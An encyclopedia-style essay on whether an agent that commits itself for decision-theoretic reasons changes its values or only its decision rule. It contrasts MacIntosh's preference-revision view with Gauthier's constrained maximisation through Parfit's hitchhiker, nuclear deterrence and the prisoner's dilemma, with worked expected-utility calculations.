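# Whether self-modification for decision-theoretic reasons changes an agent's values or only its actions

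## Commitments, decision rules and values

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, state or computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. On the standard account, a rational agent compares the actions still open to it and takes the one with the best expected results. Choosing this way can leave the agent worse off when other people act on what they expect it to do later. A borrower who would default whenever that was cheaper will find no lender, and so will end up with less money than a borrower who would repay.

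An agent in that position has a reason to change something about itself or its circumstances. It can sign a contract, adopt a new decision rule, or come to want different things. Ordinary speech and much of the academic literature use the word "commitment" for all three. Philosophers, economists and decision theorists disagree about which of them a commitment is, and therefore about whether an agent that commits itself for sound reasons changes its values or only its behaviour.

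### What an agent wants and how it decides

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants only because, and only as long as, it helps to bring about something else it wants. The online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a woman whose sister has pneumonia. She wants to give her sister penicillin and she wants her sister to live, but if she came to think that penicillin was lethal, she would fight to keep it away from her sister. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, makes the same distinction but calls terminal values "intrinsic" or "basic" preferences. He writes that an agent prefers a mere means "only if and while it so helps".

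A utility function is the formal stand-in for an agent's terminal values. It gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. In the penicillin example the sister's survival gets 1 and her death 0. The agent's beliefs then supply the chance of each outcome under each action, say a 0.9 chance of survival with penicillin and 0.3 without. What remains is the decision rule, the procedure that takes the agent from its beliefs and utility function to a choice. The usual rule is to take the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

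EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Penicillin scores 0.9 and doing without it scores 0.3. The drug itself has no entry in the utility function. Its value comes entirely from the probabilities, which is why a change of belief can wipe it out.

An agent's values and its decision rule can vary separately. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three rules for agents who all maximise expected utility and may all want the same things. The rules differ only in how the agent works out what would happen if it took a given action. Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard rules, the agent counts only what its action would cause.

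Two further terms describe behaviour without specifying what causes it. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose a certain way in a certain situation. A policy is a list of what an agent would do in every situation it could face. A man with a disposition to hand in lost wallets may care about their owners or may only fear the police, and if the police are always around, nobody could tell which from his behaviour.

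### The hitchhiker, the deterrent and the prisoners

The best-known case of a commitment that benefits the agent who makes it comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver is a stranger. Parfit has no money with him, so he offers the stranger a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see this, so Parfit spends the night in the desert and is worse off than if he had been trustworthy.

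Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, so the traveller cannot get home by deciding to keep a promise he knows he will break. If he can make that decision, he must already believe that he will stop being never self-denying.

Decision theorists call the case Parfit's hitchhiker. The stakes are higher in the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, where the traveller is dying, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, the fare is $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose first that the driver never errs and rescues only those who will pay. Reaching the city and keeping the fare would be worth $1,000,000, and reaching it and paying is worth $999,000. A traveller who would refuse to pay is left in the desert, which is worth $0.

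The comparison hardly changes if the driver sometimes makes mistakes. At 99% accuracy, a payer can expect 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 and a refuser 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The payer does better as long as the driver's accuracy is very slightly above 50%. The online entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* similarly notes that when the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, even a modest shift in the chance of survival can be worth more than the fare.

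The traveller has the same utility function in the city as he had in the desert. The only difference is that he has already been rescued, and refusing to pay cannot undo that.

Threats raise the same difficulty as promises. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the culprits but kill millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that it could be morally right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. MacIntosh simplifies the case to a defender who wants to minimize total harm. Intending to retaliate serves that aim, even though retaliating can only add to the harm. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already noticed that making it more certain that a threat would be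 carried out makes it less likely that the threatener will have to do so.

Most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, so whoever wants the intention also wants the act. A deterrent intention also has what Kavka calls autonomous effects. It influences the enemy whether or not anyone ever acts on it, so the defender may strongly want to have it without wanting to retaliate at all. Wanting the intention does not produce it, though. The defender can pledge to retaliate, but for Kavka this is only trying to intend, since a rational agent's intentions depend on its reasons for the act itself. He later presented the same difficulty more simply in the toxin puzzle, which offers a prize for merely intending to drink something unpleasant.

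In the prisoner's dilemma, both parties have the problem at once. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two forward-looking players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Morris and Ripstein point out in *Practical Reason and Preference* that a prior agreement does not help, because each player has the same incentive to break it. Unselfish people can face the same dilemma, as when parents buy ever larger cars to protect their children from other parents' large cars.

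If the players can read each other before they choose, a player who cooperates with everybody still gets 0 from a defector. One who cooperates only with others of the same kind gets 3 from them and 1 from a defector, who also gets 1. Conditional cooperation can do better than defection even when the reading is imperfect. If each player classifies the other correctly with probability *p*, a conditional cooperator among its own kind can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² and a defector among them 5 − 4*p*, so conditional cooperation does better once *p* passes about 0.63. The philosopher David Gauthier, whose work Morris and Ripstein discuss, calls agents who are partly legible in this way "translucent".

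MacIntosh sees the same pattern in deterrence and the prisoner's dilemma, and the hitchhiker case fits it too. Others treat the agent well only if it does not choose by maximising on its current preferences, so the agent seems to have reason, by those same preferences, to stop acting on them. The cases differ in what the agent gives up and when. The traveller hands over his 1,000 every time, and the cooperator gives up the chance of a payoff of 5 in every game. A defender gives up nothing if the threat works, but has to do something terrible that no longer helps anyone if it fails, which may be why so many people find deterrence the hardest of these cases.

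### Binding oneself

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he got the idea of commitment in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then observed commitment in foreign-aid and military negotiations for five years. He summarized the idea as "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His main example in 1956 is a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, the seller knows it, and he would like to pay $16,000. Just saying that he will go no higher would not convince the seller. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The bet changes the payoffs of the deals available to him, but he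 likes the house as much as before and still takes whatever deal is best for him.

Schelling says that the other side must see a commitment and that it must be hard to undo. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and then the bet would only have moved the haggling to a different person. Promises need a somewhat different arrangement, because the recipient has to be able to count on them. A company's legal "right" to be sued looks like a burden once a suit arrives, but without it few would lend to the company or sign contracts with it. Where no such institution exists, a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, may struggle to find a way to make the promise hold. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit some act in front of his captor that the captor could use to blackmail him.

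The political theorist Jon Elster approached binding through the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), people bind themselves to protect against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, in which a plan that looked best beforehand no longer looks best when it is time to act. They do it by removing options, making them costlier or slower to obtain, or keeping themselves from knowing that the options exist. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) distinguishes strategic precommitment, which is meant to influence other people, from non-strategic precommitment. Ulysses would need the ropes even if he were alone, because he is trying to control himself, whereas the stranded traveller is trying to influence the driver, so a commitment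 helps only if the driver can see it.

Precommitment, in the broad sense, is any step taken now to make a later choice certain, or credible to others. Self-binding, which the house buyer and Ulysses use, is a narrower kind that removes or penalises later options without changing the agent's decision rule or values. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes precommitment devices similarly, as altering the choice situation or the incentives. Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own decision rule or utility function, and it can also serve as a precommitment.

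### Three ways to make the traveller pay

In the desert case, suppose the driver predicts perfectly and the traveller can change one thing before the car arrives. He can post a bond of 2,000, which he loses if he reaches the city and does not pay. He can adopt the rule "carry out plans that were worth adopting". Or he can come to care about paying people who rescue him, so that doing so is worth 2,000 to him. The table shows what each choice is worth to him once he is in the city, according to the utility function he has then.

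| Alteration | Paying | Refusing | What he does | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Refuses | Nothing |
| Bond | 999,000 | 998,000 | Pays | His options |
| New rule | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Pays | His decision rule |
| New value | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | Pays | His utility function |

The bond applies Schelling's bet to a promise. Any sum above 1,000 would work, and it need not cost the traveller anything, since he gets it back when he pays the driver. But the holder must be reliable. A third party holding the bond would get nothing if the traveller paid his fare, so if the traveller telephoned from the city and offered 500 for his release, the holder would have good reason to accept. A driver who foresees this will not stop. External enforcement also tends to use up resources, which is Morris and Ripstein's objection to sanctions as a solution to the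 prisoner's dilemma.

With the new rule, his payoffs in the city are unchanged. Refusing is still worth 1,000 more to him than paying, and he knows it. In the desert he compared whole plans, and "take the ride and pay" was worth 999,000, against 0 for any plan to refuse that the driver would detect. In the city he follows his rule and carries out the plan he chose, without comparing paying and refusing again. He pays although he would prefer to keep the money, whereas the man with the bond pays because he now prefers to.

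The traveller with the new value again chooses whichever action scores higher, which is now paying. But his concern for rescuers has to be a terminal value. If he wanted to pay only as a means to getting the ride, he would stop wanting to once he reached the city, much as a doctor stops wanting to give penicillin once the patient is well. He has therefore undergone a preference revision, replacing one terminal value with another because having the new one served the old one. He scores 1,001,000 only because the score now reflects his new value. By his old values he ends up with 999,000, the same as the other travellers who pay, so he is no richer than they are.

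People cannot usually revise their preferences on demand. Parfit's examples of ways we can alter our motives over time include habits, changing work or home, reading certain books and having children, and Kavka suggests a programme of re-education. These methods are too slow for a man dying of thirst, so the example is idealised. The driver has no reason to care which alteration the traveller has made, because each one leaves the traveller disposed to pay. The differences would show only in other situations.

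Kavka gives his defender similar options. The defender can bind himself by handing retaliation over to a machine or to another person known to be keen on punishing. Failing that, he can turn his future self into the retaliator. Kavka mostly has in mind a future self who weighs reasons differently, for instance one who prefers retribution to the lives of innocent people. In a footnote, he allows that the defender might instead make himself irrational, so that his intentions no longer follow his reasons, but he thinks this less likely to succeed. The footnote comes close to distinguishing a new value from a new rule, though Kavka does not pursue the distinction.

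Parfit does not dwell on the distinction either. His trustworthy man is "disposed to keep my promises even when doing so will be worse for me", and to save words Parfit calls both desires and dispositions "motives". That description fits the traveller with the new rule. It also fits the traveller with the new value, if "worse for me" leaves out his concern for rescuers. Saying that the traveller "committed himself" to paying fits both of these cases and the one with the bond. When there is a bond or a rope, it is easy enough to say what has happened. When an agent has only made up its mind, and later keeps its word to its own disadvantage, it is much harder to tell whether it has changed its options, its way of deciding, or what it cares about.

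## The view that the agent's values change

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, thinks that an agent that rationally commits itself changes what it cares about. He developed this view in several papers between 1991 and 1993, mostly using the deterrence case, and returned to it in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013). On his account, the agent follows the same decision rule before and after the commitment, maximising expected utility, but its terminal values change. This is what happens when the stranded traveller comes to care about paying his rescuer. If the traveller merely adopts a rule of carrying out his plans, he would still prefer to keep the money, so by MacIntosh's standards he pays irrationally.

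### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice is rational only if it maximises on the preferences that the agent has when it makes the choice.
2. A rational agent can sincerely intend only what it expects to find rational when the time comes.
3. In some situations an agent would do better, by its present preferences, if other people could see that it will later act against them.
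4. A rational agent can meet that condition only by having different preferences when it comes to act.
5. So in those situations a rational agent replaces its terminal values, and then maximises on the new ones.

In the deterrence case, the defender's wish to minimise harm gives him no reason to retaliate after an attack, and his enemy can see that. If he comes to prefer retaliation, the enemy can see that too, and an attack becomes unlikely. Adopting this preference therefore best serves his original value. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating best serves his new one. He acts on the preferences he has at the time, both when he adopts the new preference and when he retaliates.

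The third premise holds only in rather special conditions. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, points out that the paradox disappears if retaliation would serve some real purpose, for instance because the defender has staked his reputation on it. It also disappears if forming the intention is wrong to begin with. MacIntosh rules out the first possibility by assuming that everyone will die in the exchange, so retaliation could not deter anyone afterwards.

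To support the fourth premise, MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, considers what an intention to retaliate might be other than a new preference. A promise to himself would give the defender no reason to retaliate, because he cares only about harm and not about keeping promises. If he instead made up his mind and stopped thinking about it, an attack would give him every reason to start thinking again, because that could prevent further harm. If he had somehow deadened himself to that reason, he would be retaliating in a daze, which is hardly a free and rational choice. A new preference avoids these problems because it gives him a reason to retaliate when he has to do it.

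MacIntosh's main opponent, David Gauthier, rejects the first premise. Gauthier thinks an action can be rational because it expresses a disposition that was worth adopting, even if the agent would now prefer to do something else. MacIntosh (1991) replies in *Preference's Progress* that someone who acts for a reason can say he did it either because he wanted to or because he had to in order to get something he wanted. If neither is true, something may have caused his behaviour, but he had no conclusive reason for it.

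How much this argument settles depends on what a preference is. In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), MacIntosh writes that to prefer something just is to be inclined to choose it, or to choose whatever makes it more likely. That makes the first premise close to true by definition. It also nearly guarantees that a committed agent has changed its preferences, since anyone who became ready to retaliate would thereby have come to prefer retaliating. The conclusion is more interesting if a preference is more than a readiness to choose, and in *Preference's Progress* MacIntosh assumes that we can identify preferences independently of any particular behaviour. But then he needs a further argument that agents cannot rationally act against their preferences, which Gauthier can dispute.

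### Useful things and useful wants

MacIntosh distinguishes an instrumental preference from an instrumental reason to adopt a terminal preference. An agent who acts on such a reason comes to want a thing for its own sake, but adopts that preference because *wanting the thing* would bring about something else.

A student who wants good grades only to get into graduate school has an instrumental preference. If the school could tell who loves the subject for its own sake and admitted nobody else, she would have just as practical a reason to come to love the subject, but that love would have to be a terminal value. If she acquired it, she would still have it after she got in. MacIntosh's own everyday example is a teenager who wants other people's acceptance and finds he can get it only if he stops depending on their approval.

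MacIntosh says philosophers usually recognise three reasons for preferring a thing. It may be objectively good. It may have a property that the agent already likes in things, as when someone who likes Fellini's films learns that tonight's film is one of his. Or it may help to cause something the agent already wants, as the grades do. MacIntosh adds a fourth reason, that *preferring* the thing would help to cause something the agent already wants. Unlike the first three, this reason is about the agent's attitude to the thing, and it can hold even when the thing itself has nothing to recommend it. The defender, for example, sees merit in being someone who prefers retaliation, though he sees none in retaliation itself.

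This gives MacIntosh a way to assess terminal values, which many philosophers in the tradition of Hume regard as beyond rational criticism. Let EU<sub>P</sub>(*Q*) be the expected utility of having preferences *Q*, as measured by preferences *P*. An agent's present preferences *P* are rational if

EU<sub>P</sub>(*P*) ≥ EU<sub>P</sub>(*Q*) for every alternative *Q*.

MacIntosh calls such preferences "self-maximizing". Most preferences are self-maximizing, because people who want something tend to work towards it, which usually makes it more likely. The defender's preference for minimal harm is not, because he would satisfy it better if he had a different preference.

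### The numbers in the deterrence case

MacIntosh supposes that retaliation would cause 50 harms, and that an attack followed by retaliation would cause 100, so the attack itself must account for the other 50. If the defender prefers retaliation, there is a 0.99 chance that no attack comes, which MacIntosh counts as 100 harms saved. There is a 0.01 chance of attack and retaliation, which he counts as 100 harms suffered. He gives the expected utility as 97.9, but this is a slip, since

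0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98.

He compares this with 50, the number of harms that the defender saves by refraining from retaliation. The preference for retaliation wins easily.

The slip makes no difference, but the comparison is a problem. The figure of 50 is what refraining saves once the enemy has attacked, while the figure of 98 applies beforehand, when an attack is only a possibility. MacIntosh says the two are comparable because nobody can both have the preference and refrain from acting on it. That shows the defender has to give up one or the other, but it doesn't show that a figure conditional on an attack can be compared directly with one based on a 1% chance of one.

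A fair comparison would consider two defenders before any attack, one with the new preference and one without. This requires the probability that the enemy attacks someone who would not retaliate, which the calculation leaves out. If we call that probability *q*, the expected number of harms is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the defender with the new preference and 50*q* for the defender without it.

In MacIntosh's story the enemy is certain to attack a defender who would not retaliate, so *q* is 1 and the comparison is 1 harm against 50. Out of a possible 100, the first defender saves 99 and the second saves 50. The figure of 50 is therefore correct for this enemy, but it should be compared with 99, not 98. With a less aggressive enemy the result can change. If *q* is 0.02, the two defenders do equally well, and if *q* is lower, the defender does better to keep his old values.

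More generally, if *p* is the chance of attack once the defender has changed, the change reduces expected harm only when 100*p* is less than 50*q*, so it must cut the chance of attack by more than half. The cut must be larger if the retaliation is more destructive. If retaliation caused 4,950 harms instead of 50, a 1% chance of it would cancel the whole benefit, even against an enemy who was certain to attack without the change. MacIntosh's conclusion is sound for the case he describes, but it depends on those odds and would not apply to every nuclear power that relies on threats.

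MacIntosh agrees that a defender who hates harm starts out with an instrumental preference against retaliating. But he thinks instrumental preferences provide no reasons of their own, so this one gives the defender no extra reason not to want to retaliate. Refraining matters to the defender only because of the harm it avoids, and the calculation already includes that harm.

### The smallest change that works

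Suppose the defender acquires the preference, the enemy attacks, and the defender then learns that the enemy had arranged in advance for the attack to go ahead whatever anyone did. The new preference could never have done any good, but if it is simply a preference for retaliating when attacked, the defender still has to act on it.

To avoid this, MacIntosh narrows the preference. The defender should come to prefer minimal harm except after an attack by someone whom his readiness to retaliate would have deterred. An attack does not prove that the attacker was undeterrable, because deterring someone only means making him less likely to attack. If the defender's readiness to retaliate lowered an enemy's chance of attacking from 1 to 0.01, that enemy was deterrable, and the defender retaliates if the enemy attacks anyway.

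This clause could give an enemy a reason to make himself undeterrable, or to appear so. If he can commit himself first, as Schelling's house buyer did, a defender with the narrow preference will not retaliate against him. MacIntosh avoids this problem by stipulating that the enemy cannot choose whether he is deterrable. Without that stipulation, the best preference to adopt might be a cruder one with fewer exceptions.

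MacIntosh also requires that the revision be the "minimum mutilation" that achieves its purpose. The old value is still worth having outside the exceptional case, because someone who hates harm will usually prevent it. So the defender should go on hating harm in general, except for retaliation against deterrable attackers, and he will then behave as he did before in nearly every situation. MacIntosh sees nothing incoherent in treating similar harms differently, because the defender's attitude is toward a whole package, and harm he had to be ready to inflict to prevent an attack belongs to a different package from other harm. The defender now cares about this distinction, which he was indifferent to before.

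The right revision can be hard to find. *Preference's Progress* uses a calculation to show that, in the prisoner's dilemma, coming to prefer joint cooperation to exploiting the other player is not enough to give a player reason to cooperate. Suppose a player with this new ranking values joint cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, joint defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. The players choose in secret, and he thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. Because the two are equal, his changed values still give him no reason to cooperate.

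MacIntosh therefore makes the new preferences depend on what the other player is like. From most to least preferred, they are:

1. defecting against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against anyone who would cooperate, or defect, no matter what
2. the outcome in which both players cooperate
3. cooperating with players whose own first two preferences are like these, unless they are likely to defect
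4. exploiting a player of that kind
5. cooperating while the other player defects

When two such players meet, the first preference does not apply. Cooperating is sure to satisfy each player's third preference and will probably satisfy the second, whereas defecting could satisfy only the fourth. So both cooperate, even in secret. The definition also avoids circularity. If each player preferred to cooperate only if the other did, neither would have a definite preference for the other to respond to.

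These players still exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. They have given up exploitation only where being willing to exploit would have made them worse off, as one would expect from the smallest change that works. MacIntosh says that they have come to care about doing the right thing for its own sake. But their concern for others seems rather limited if it does not extend to the most trusting people they meet.

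### Dropping the preference after an attack

Once the enemy has attacked, the defender's new preference has failed to serve its purpose, and acting on it will only cause more harm, so it seems he should now give it up. Mark Vorobej made much the same point against Gauthier in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986). As MacIntosh reports the argument, a retaliatory disposition is the best one to have before an attack but not afterwards, so an agent who keeps choosing the best disposition will switch. A clever enemy can foresee this, so the threat will not deter him.

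MacIntosh accepts this argument against Gauthier but thinks his own view escapes it. Gauthier's defender is still averse to harm after the attack, so he still has a reason to switch. MacIntosh's defender no longer has that aversion in its old, unrestricted form. He now prefers retaliation to minimal harm in exactly this situation, so he has no reason to revert. He acquired this preference for a purpose that has failed, which would undermine it if it were instrumental, but he wants retaliation for its own sake.

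According to *Retaliation Rationalized*, a defender whose values have changed would have reason to change again only if doing so would serve his new values. MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who, out of concern for the defender's character, will not let him retaliate but offers to retaliate for him if he becomes a pacifist. The defender should accept, because he wants the retaliation to happen and this is the way to get it. A defender who only followed a rule of carrying out his own plans would not have this reason to accept. So the two kinds of commitment can lead to different behaviour, at least in a case as unusual as this one.

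David Lewis and Kavka both doubted that acquiring a preference for retaliation would make retaliating rational. The new preference has to compete with everything else the agent wants, and if a defender still hates killing, his other preferences may outweigh it. MacIntosh answers that the defender has to revise his whole ranking of preferences so that, if a deterrable enemy attacks, he prefers retaliation to everything else.

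His reply is consistent if it includes that requirement, but the requirement is demanding. The smallest revision affects few situations, but it has to be complete in those situations. If any of the old, unrestricted aversion survives and is strong enough, the defender will return to it after an attack, and an enemy who can read his character will know this.

MacIntosh adds that the defender will have no reason to regret what he has become, since he will judge the decision by his new values. That is true, but anyone who shares his original values can still see that the bet has gone badly wrong.

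### Rogue preferences, machines and bad faith

Someone might object that the defender has put himself under the control of a rogue preference, and might as well have handed the decision to a machine. MacIntosh replies that a rogue preference would conflict with the rest of what the defender wants. The revised defender has a single coherent ranking, which he adopted knowingly, and he retaliates because, all things considered, he wants to. MacIntosh counts these current preferences as the defender's "real" ones.

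MacIntosh thinks some commitments do work like a machine. In the 2013 paper he imagines a defender who straps himself into an exoskeleton that will force his finger onto the button. It may be rational to put it on, but when it moves his finger he is not acting at all. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, a man puts slow-acting poison in someone's soup and has a change of heart after his victim has eaten it. There is no antidote, and he holds the dying person's hand and weeps. He killed freely, but after the meal he was no longer choosing to kill. A defender with a retaliation machine could likewise come to regret the killing when he can no longer stop it. A defender whose values had changed would not regret it, and would refuse a chance to call off the missiles.

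This answers the charge that he is no better than a machine. It may not reassure anyone worried about what he would do, because with a machine there is still a person who would stop it if he could.

The charge of bad faith is that nobody could go from hating harm to preferring it without deceiving himself. MacIntosh points out that the defender's beliefs need not change. The defender knows throughout that retaliation kills people, and only his attitude to killing them in this situation changes. Adopting a belief because it is useful would violate the standard that beliefs should follow evidence. MacIntosh can find no corresponding standard against changing terminal values because the change is useful.

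In 2013 MacIntosh went further and argued that the charge leads to contradictions. Part of his case concerns theories that require agents to do whatever advances their desires but forbid them to intend actions that do not. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make the defender want to retaliate. Such a theory would require the defender to accept, since that is his best protection against an attack. MacIntosh thinks it would also forbid him to accept, since he would end up with a forbidden intention. The contradiction follows only if it is always irrational to do something that leads to an irrational intention. Kavka, for one, thinks it can be rational to arrange a change in oneself that is not itself rational. On that view the defender should accept the offer, even though the preference he ends up with is still a corruption.

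The charge also has a moral version, which Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes as the most famous philosophical criticism of nuclear deterrence. It holds that no truly moral agent who understood what retaliation involves could be willing to carry it out, even if the threat worked. MacIntosh's main claim is about rationality, and a rational preference could still be immoral. But he also suggests that an agent remains moral if she began with moral values and reasoned correctly from them to her new ones. Her morality would then depend on her history, so if two people were equally eager to launch the same missiles, one of them might be good because she used to hate harm. Few people who share the original worry are likely to accept this conclusion.

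### Getting what one used to want

An agent that gives up a value in order to serve it may not gain anything by doing so. MacIntosh tests this with two examples about marbles. In the first, you want as many of my marbles as possible, and I am tired of guarding them. I offer you five if you come to want exactly five, and none otherwise. Changing your preference gets you more marbles, and you will be pleased to have them. In the second, I offer you five only if you come to hate marbles, so if you changed your preference, you would get five marbles and wish you had none.

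MacIntosh thinks that you should change even in the second version. He distinguishes satisfying a preference, which requires only that what you wanted comes about, from utility, which also requires that you still want it when it does. He argues that rational agents aim at satisfaction. People buy life insurance so that their families will be secure after they die, although they will not be there to want or enjoy that security. This would be irrational if rationality required us to aim only at things we would still want when we got them.

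Someone who thinks we should give weight to our future desires will still resist the second version, since the person who hates marbles has to live with them. Life insurance puts no one in that position. The deterrence case does not depend on this dispute, because the defender's new preference is about what to do after an attack. If the threat works, there is no attack and he has nothing to be frustrated about.

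MacIntosh also asks whether the agent who changes is still the same person. He imagines Christ, who wants to minimize harm, facing an enemy he can deter only by acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove. If someone wiped Christ's brain and installed Strangelove's psychology, Christ would be gone. But if Christ's values changed because he saw that the change would serve his original values, MacIntosh thinks Christ would survive, much as people survive changing their beliefs in response to evidence. He regards persons as things that update themselves for reasons, so changing in this way is a normal part of continuing to be the same person.

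Strangelove is a misleading example by MacIntosh's own standards, because the smallest revision to Christ's values would leave him loving people in every situation but one. The argument is also strongest for agents whose values respond directly to reasons. MacIntosh believes that a fully rational agent's values would, but he allows that real people may need a pill, a hypnotist or new companions. Someone who takes the pill chooses it for good reasons, but the pill changes his values chemically. His case therefore falls between the Christ who reasons his way to new values and the one whose brain somebody wiped.

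## The view that only the disposition to choose changes

David Gauthier, MacIntosh's main opponent, argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that an agent can commit itself to a new way of choosing while wanting exactly what it wanted before. The stranded traveller with the new rule is an example.

### The constrained maximiser

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser usually does the same, but she will do her part in a plan that benefits everyone if she expects the others to do theirs. The plan must give her roughly what a fair bargain would, and she must expect to do better by cooperating than she would if everybody acted alone, even allowing for the chance that somebody lets her down. Morris and Ripstein explain that she insists on fair terms because people with stricter standards would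 exploit her if she accepted worse ones, and people would recognise her as an exploiter and exclude her if she held out for better ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates conditionally. On MacIntosh's reading, she defects even against people who cooperate unconditionally, because she can exploit them without losing anyone's cooperation.

A shrewd trader who keeps his word to protect his reputation is maximising over a longer period, and he would cheat on the last deal before he retired, unlike a constrained maximiser, who would keep that deal too. Gauthier's point is that she reasons differently from the trader, not that she is better at working out how to get what she wants.

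The agent's preferences stay as they were because they are her reason for adopting the disposition, and Gauthier uses the same payoffs to judge how well it serves her. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes the disposition as constraining how far the agent maximises the satisfaction of her preferences. If she had come to prefer cooperating, it would have nothing to constrain. Gauthier also wants to show that people who care nothing for each other have reason to keep their agreements, so he cannot assume that they like keeping them.

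Gauthier's agent and MacIntosh's would react differently if an accident interfered with their choices. Suppose a player posts a letter saying that she cooperates, but the post office garbles it and the game counts her as having defected against another cooperator. Gauthier's player would be pleased, since she has wanted the higher payoff all along, while MacIntosh's would be sorry, because she now prefers cooperating with another cooperator to exploiting him.

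This comparison assumes that we can learn what someone prefers without relying on what she does in the dilemma itself. Gauthier's account of preference is meant to allow this. As Morris and Ripstein report it, preferences have two sides, what people say they favour and what they are disposed to choose, and people get consistent guidance from reason only where the two agree. The two seem to conflict in a constrained maximiser, who says she would rather have 5 and then settles for 3. Gauthier has to say that her cooperation doesn't reveal a preference for cooperating. He can point out that she takes the highest payoff everywhere else, but his opponents can answer that this only shows how narrow her new preference is.

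### When the disposition pays

In chapter 6 of his book, Gauthier works out how well constrained maximisers must be able to recognise each other. He sets the payoff for exploiting another player at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player *u*″, and mutual defection gives each a smaller payoff, *u*′. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for a cooperator and is exploited, and *r* the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

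A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*. The two cooperate with probability *p* and otherwise both defect. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximiser, who either exploits her or ends up in mutual defection with her. Her expected utility is

*r*[*pu*″ + (1 − *p*)*u*′] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*u*′ = *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward maximiser in the same population gets 1 when he manages to exploit somebody, which happens with probability *rq*, and *u*′ the rest of the time. His expected utility is

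*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Her figure is higher than his if *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right compares what an exploiter gains with what cooperators gain, both measured from mutual defection. The second is the loss from sometimes mistaking a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator, and it grows as straightforward maximisers become more common.

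Dividing the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 5 gives *u*″ = 0.6 and *u*′ = 0.2. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the threshold is 0.8/0.4 + 0.1/0.2 = 2.5, so the disposition is advantageous if *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. The threshold falls to about 2.06 if nine people in ten are constrained maximisers and rises to 6.5 if one in ten is.

Suppose that each player judges a stranger's character correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other player. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability 0.64, and a straightforward maximiser deceives a constrained one with probability 0.2. The ratio of these probabilities is 3.2, which is above the threshold of 2.5. At 75% accuracy the ratio is 2.25, and a person would do better as a straightforward maximiser. The break-even accuracy is about 77%.

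The formula assumes that two constrained maximisers both defect whenever either fails to recognise the other. But if only one of them fails, he defects while the other cooperates, and so exploits him by accident. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) extends the model to allow for this. In the example, allowing for it lowers the break-even accuracy to about 68%, because an accidental exploiter and his victim get 1 between them, whereas two defectors get 0.4, and a constrained maximiser is as likely to be the exploiter as the victim.

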